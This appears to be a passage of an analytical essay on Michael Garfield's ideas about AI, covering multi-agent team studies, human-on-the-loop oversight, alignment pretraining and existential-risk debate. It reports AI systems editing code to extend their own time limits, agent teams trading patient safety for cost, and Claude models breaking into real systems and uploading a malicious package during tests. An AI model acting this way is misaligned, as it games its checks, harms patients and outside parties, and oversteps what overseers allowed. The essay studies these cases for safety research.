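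A reader objected in a comment on Garfield's essay that arguments for erasing the difference between organisms and machines serve "urban technocapitalist systems", often without the people who make them realising it. For example, a company that sells a companion chatbot profits when customers feel they have a friend, and it can alter or withdraw the chatbot whenever it likes. Living things also keep themselves going and have something to lose if they fail, whereas a chatbot runs for as long as somebody pays for the servers. Describing organisms and machines as a continuum can make it sound narrow-minded to point out these differences.

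Levin reasonably replies that not every description is acceptable, because whoever uses one has to specify what it allows them to do and then test whether it works. He also largely agrees that the machines people have built so far are unlike life. Garfield warns that it is harmful to treat something as sentient when it isn't, or as not sentient when it is. He asks of any such description, "when and for whom is it useful?"

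That is also the objector's question, and pragmatism alone does not answer it, because a description that works very well for the seller can work badly for the customer. But a society can draw a line for a purpose even where nature has none. For example, people mature gradually, but the law treats them as adults from a particular birthday. The law could likewise hold companies responsible for chatbots as products while biologists continue to study half-living machines.

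### Groups of AI agents

If intelligence is spread across many systems, it matters how well those systems work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, since catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore showed which aim the agents favoured.

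The teams mostly sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Neither a model's ability nor its record on one task reliably predicted how safely it would behave in a team.

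Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, which explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and give one coder authority to fix any part of the program.

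Those agents all had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to the society Garfield describes. Across 77 scenarios, the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code. They compared these teams with one coordinator that served every user. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget and could message each other, they achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams were often passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

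At the clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients, and in some scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient in those scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Garfield's essay is useful here because he says a self loses power when its capacity to gather information is out of balance with its capacity to act. Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy that didn't require a central planner. They told every agent not to fob off urgent patients, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's original 84.3%.

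Both studies are evidence against the idea that a group becomes wiser as it gains members. They are a weaker test of Garfield's principle, because each team consisted of copies of one model. Nine copies of Claude with different job titles are still one kind of intelligence, and Garfield means differences like those between a brain and an ant colony.

Copies of a model can also get stuck in ways that a mixed crowd does not. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that shared a model all received the same traffic warning and kept avoiding a road after it had become the emptier one. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, while no agent did. People may have done better because they reacted to the warning in more varied ways, though the experiment could not isolate that cause.

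Even trivial differences between AI agents can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running on each of two models completed an average of 7.25 jobs when every agent's prompt contained a different number, compared with 5.12 and 5.50 when all nine prompts contained the same number. The agents chose the main option about equally often in both conditions, but the different numbers spread those choices more evenly across the groups. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number its prompt contained.

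This is still variety in what agents read. A closer test of Garfield's idea would vary the agents themselves. Farrell and colleagues propose something like it, an ecology of models that encode different perspectives and debate one another. Such a group would still need rules for working together. Ant colonies manage without a supervisor, but natural selection has favoured well-coordinated colonies for more than a hundred million years. Somebody has to design the rules for a newly assembled team of AI agents because it has no such history.

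## What the view implies for AI risk and alignment

Whoever writes the rules for a group of AI agents also has to decide when a person can overrule the agents. Garfield took the name of his project from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty that raised this question about weapons. The report sorts robotic weapons into three kinds. With a human in the loop, the robot fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

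A weapon in the middle category, with a person on the loop, may in practice be fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person supervised it so loosely that the supervision made no real difference. Even a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons agreed that an operator who rubber-stamps attacks provides no effective oversight.

Garfield thinks the middle category describes human life in general. People have little control over their heartbeat or a sneeze, and nobody chooses their parents or preschool teachers. A president can veto laws but doesn't write the legislation for every county. He calls the other two categories "weird edge cases", since nobody is in complete control or completely helpless. He told OSV that he wanted a middle ground between people who feel technology has shut them out of decisions and the technology leaders who seem to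 make every decision.

He also doubts that any machine acts entirely independently of people, because people made earlier choices that led to its actions. His example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art collective's program that bought ten ecstasy pills online and had them posted to a gallery. Some person has to be responsible for the purchase because the program cannot be.

This is a sensible way to think about human limits, but it matters for policy that people decide how much a weapon's operator can see and how many seconds she has to intervene. They could decide otherwise, whereas nobody chose to make a sneeze hard to stop. If we treat both as simply the human condition, a company's design choice can seem unavoidable.

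### What a veto needs

Garfield's comparison of a human on the loop to a president is a useful test of this kind of oversight. The US Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to return a bill. Staff can read the bill before it has any force, and nobody disputes the president's authority to reject it. But Garfield's example of a human on the loop is an operator who can call off retaliation against a suspected missile. The operator may have only minutes to decide, and may be relying on the same sensors that raised a false alarm.

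AI agents pose a less dramatic version of the problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to set out what supervising these agents requires. A supervisor has to know what the agent can and cannot do and see what it is doing, because otherwise she cannot tell when to pause it. She also has to be able to change its behaviour and step in early enough, and her employer has to give her the time, training and authority to do all of this.

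One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers set time limits for experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results could easily have missed this.

Better agents can be harder to oversee, because a supervisor who has watched hundreds of correct actions tends to stop looking. Garfield makes the same point to the podcaster Curt Doty in *SESSIONS with Michael Garfield*, citing Nicholas Carr's account of airline pilots who grew complacent with autopilot. He wants AI to support human decisions without replacing them, and thinks people are probably wrong to give it control of life-critical systems.

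If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, even an alert supervisor who needs a minute to judge each one can check only a tenth of them. Checking everything would remove most of the reason for using an agent. Passi and Singh therefore want designers to add friction at chosen points. For example, an agent might have to wait for a person before deleting files.

Without these conditions, putting a person on the loop can make matters worse. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the researcher Johann Laux said that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, even if the human does it badly. The overseer may also take the blame for the machine's mistakes. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes in which people first blamed the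 pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down.

Those pilots lacked the knowledge they needed to overrule the system because Boeing had not described it in their manual before the first crash, which is a different problem from complacency. Laux wants researchers to test whether overseers can do the job. Otherwise, an organisation can give an employee two pages of instructions and treat the oversight requirement as met. He expects oversight to become harder as AI systems act on their own recommendations, which moves people from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

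### The criticism of existential-risk debate

Much of the debate about AI concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Why Should "I Contain Multitudes"?* (May 2025), Garfield complained that this debate always seems to start with a question like "How do we prevent our kid from growing up to be a murderer?" He has a similar complaint about colleagues who ask how to keep AI from eroding human agency. He thinks they have already assumed that they know who "we" are and what AI and agency are, and that AI will do more harm than good. He says language models then amplify these assumptions, "giving us precisely what we fear".

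The complaint is part of Garfield's longer argument for holding beliefs loosely while the world changes fast. The argument also covers Zen, disaster survival and UFO reports. In his view, every description of the world leaves something out, and experts are often the least willing to revise theirs. He admits that nobody can act without settling on some description, but he wants people to notice when theirs has stopped working. He told OSV that "how do we prevent the horrors?" is the wrong question to ask about AI, and that people should start from the world they want.

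People can ask how to prevent a disaster without thinking it likely or believing that AI is bad on balance. Garfield is right that worries about agency depend on what agency is, and his account of autonomy as dependence on other systems would change some of them. But other worries, such as the danger of an engineered pandemic, don't depend on a theory of the self.

Holding beliefs loosely also works best when there is time to correct mistakes. Physicist Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) begins with Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. This was the kind of fixed idea Garfield warns about, and correcting it after the test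 could not help the people already exposed.

At the end of the "Multitudes" essay, Garfield promised another on why "p(doom)" is "dumb" and "p(bloom)" makes more sense. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that someone assigns to an AI catastrophe, and "p(bloom)" is presumably the probability that things go very well. No title in Garfield's list of essays up to late June 2026 contains either term, so he may not have written the argument yet, or he may have made it under another title.

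P(bloom) and p(doom) measure different things, and a plan can raise both. Suppose a cautious plan for AI has a 60% chance of leading to a flourishing world and a 2% chance of catastrophe, while a faster plan has a 70% chance and a 10% chance, with outcomes in between making up the rest. Someone who looked only at p(bloom) would choose the faster plan, and someone who looked only at p(doom) would choose the cautious one. Choosing sensibly requires both numbers and some idea of how bad and how permanent the catastrophe would be.

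### Raising AI

Garfield's alternative is to raise AI as a community raises a child, an image he was already using in 2016. In the launch essay, he writes that having a baby isn't enough, and that open-source AI will need the "parents and extended family" that Google Glass lacked. He wants many people to keep looking after an invention once it is in use.

The village image fits language models well in one respect, because a very large number of people wrote the text they learn from. AI companies have also begun to take the image rather literally, and Garfield notes in *How to Watch Spielberg's A.I., 25 Years Later* that they now hire psychiatrists to make sure their models are well adjusted.

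The comparison with raising children fits less well in other respects. Evolution gave children a need for affection and approval, which parents rely on heavily. A company can copy a model a million times, and once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. Garfield hopes for a future in which creating AI models is as common as writing, but many of those models would have no family watching over them.

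The launch essay also says that people cannot reasonably blame an inventor when somebody else turns a patent into a weapon, any more than they can blame the parents of the cult members who killed Sharon Tate. But parents are responsible for some things, such as leaving a loaded gun where a child can reach it. If AI developers are like parents, they should be responsible for the many misuses they can foresee.

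Garfield's question of how wisdom can keep pace with power applies to the people who make AI as much as to AI itself. He compares AI's young developers to the sorcerer's apprentice. He also helped run a five-week course on ethics in the age of AI. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a similar problem, in which a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it.

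Garfield's own career includes an example of restraint. A company commissioned him to study five celebrated research groups and intended to publish the study, which ran to more than eighty pages, as a handbook for innovators. The company never published it, and Garfield says this was partly because innovation for its own sake "tends to make a lot of monsters".

A reader commented on the essay that much of wisdom is slowing down, which is hard to do in a race. Garfield has some sympathy with this, and told OSV that if people are going to optimize for anything, it should perhaps be time for idle thinking, boredom and curiosity. People who oversee AI agents would benefit from that time, but selection among AI systems may favour companies that don't stop to think.

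### Training on text about AI

Researchers have tested a version of Garfield's claim that models give people what they fear. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, from scratch on text that contained different amounts of discussion of how AI systems behave. Models trained on more documents about AI systems behaving badly behaved worse. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

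In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found something similar in older Claude models. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

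These findings favour Garfield's view more than one might expect. What people write about AI does affect how models behave, and teaching a model to reason about right and wrong generalised better to new situations than training it on the test.

The experiments give less support to Garfield's criticism of the risk debate. A document that depicts an AI deceiving its makers is different from an essay on how to prevent that, and the experiments don't show that such essays do harm. If they do, developers can filter them out of the training data or add better stories, and people can go on arguing about extinction. The improvements also came from researchers who had a particular kind of misbehaviour in mind, and looking for ways to prevent it led them to write better stories for AI to learn from.

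A good upbringing may also have a limited effect. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits people intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well in a story about a dilemma may still behave badly during a long technical job. Kutasov and colleagues therefore seem to have found some welcome exceptions.

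### Harm from an ordinary task

People who worry about AI risk can reply that harmful behaviour doesn't depend on how anybody frames the debate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives good evidence for this. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

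The models had an assignment and a false belief about where they were, and they kept going even when the evidence contradicted that belief. Nothing here resembles the murderous child Garfield complains about. The assessment cannot rule out that frightening stories in the training text made some difference, but an agent trained to finish tasks could fail in this way without having read any.

In the "Multitudes" essay, Garfield advises people to notice when their description of a situation has stopped working, and these models needed to do the same. But testing a model for this skill means looking for cases where it fails, so someone first has to imagine how badly things could go. A person on the loop might not have helped, because whoever set up the tests presumably also believed they were sealed off from the internet.

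### Alignment built in

Garfield's 2026 series with Adam Safron puts him closer to the people he criticizes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is concerned with humanity's long-term survival, paid for it. The series centers on a special journal issue about world models, the internal representations a mind or machine might use to predict what will happen. Safron edited the issue with Michael Levin, the guest on the last episode.

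In his notes to the first episode (*Continual Learning*), Garfield asks how to move from "brittle, post-hoc safety patches" to "intrinsic, system-level alignment". A filter that blocks dangerous answers is a patch in this sense because it leaves the model unchanged. Garfield gives no design for the alternative. Adding good examples to a model's initial training, as Tice and colleagues did, is probably the closest approach so far.

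Built-in alignment would be valuable, but the patches would still be needed. Suppose a model's own dispositions fail in one dangerous case in a hundred, and an outside filter misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, harm gets through in one case in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred without the filter. In practice the two may fail together, for example on a well-disguised request, so the filter could help less than this.

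Work by one of Garfield's guests, Nadav Amir of the University of Ottawa, suggests why building alignment in is hard. Amir draws on Buddhist philosophy and control theory. As Garfield summarizes his argument, an agent's goals and its picture of the world create each other, so changing either changes the other. If he is right, developers cannot give a model a neutral picture of the world and then add the right goals. A model trained to complete break-ins might come to see a stranger's server mainly as a target, and so more easily overlook signs that the server was real. Applying Amir's argument to the Anthropic incidents is an interpretation, and his episode came out before Anthropic's assessment.

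The October guest was Fritz Breithaupt of the University of Pennsylvania, whose laboratory has studied how more than twenty thousand people retell stories and how AI retellings differ. In the notes, Garfield himself asks the question about alignment: "can a system that doesn't change through experience understand beings who do?"

For many practical purposes, a model with fixed weights can keep up with changes in people. A model that finished training in January can learn in June that a user has divorced and no longer wants to move abroad, and use this for the rest of the conversation. It has also read countless accounts of people changing their minds, and may understand such changes without going through them, as a historian can understand a revolution without having lived through one. But because its weights stay the same, it will have no record of the user the next day unless an outside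 memory keeps one. It will also slowly fall behind as people's habits and values change.

Whether this counts as understanding is harder to settle. In the notes to the November episode with the neurologist John Krakauer, Garfield writes that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is really thinking. Alignment researchers can make some progress without an answer, because a model that reliably acts in line with what people want is safer whether or not it understands them in a deeper sense.

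Models that do keep learning would create a different problem. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. The February 2026 slides for the talk describe current workarounds, such as text-based memory, as incomplete, but anticipate better ones soon. If a model kept learning, a safety test would describe it only as it was on the day of the test. If a million copies each learned from a different user, each could develop its own habits, and the people on the loop would have to keep checking what each had learned.
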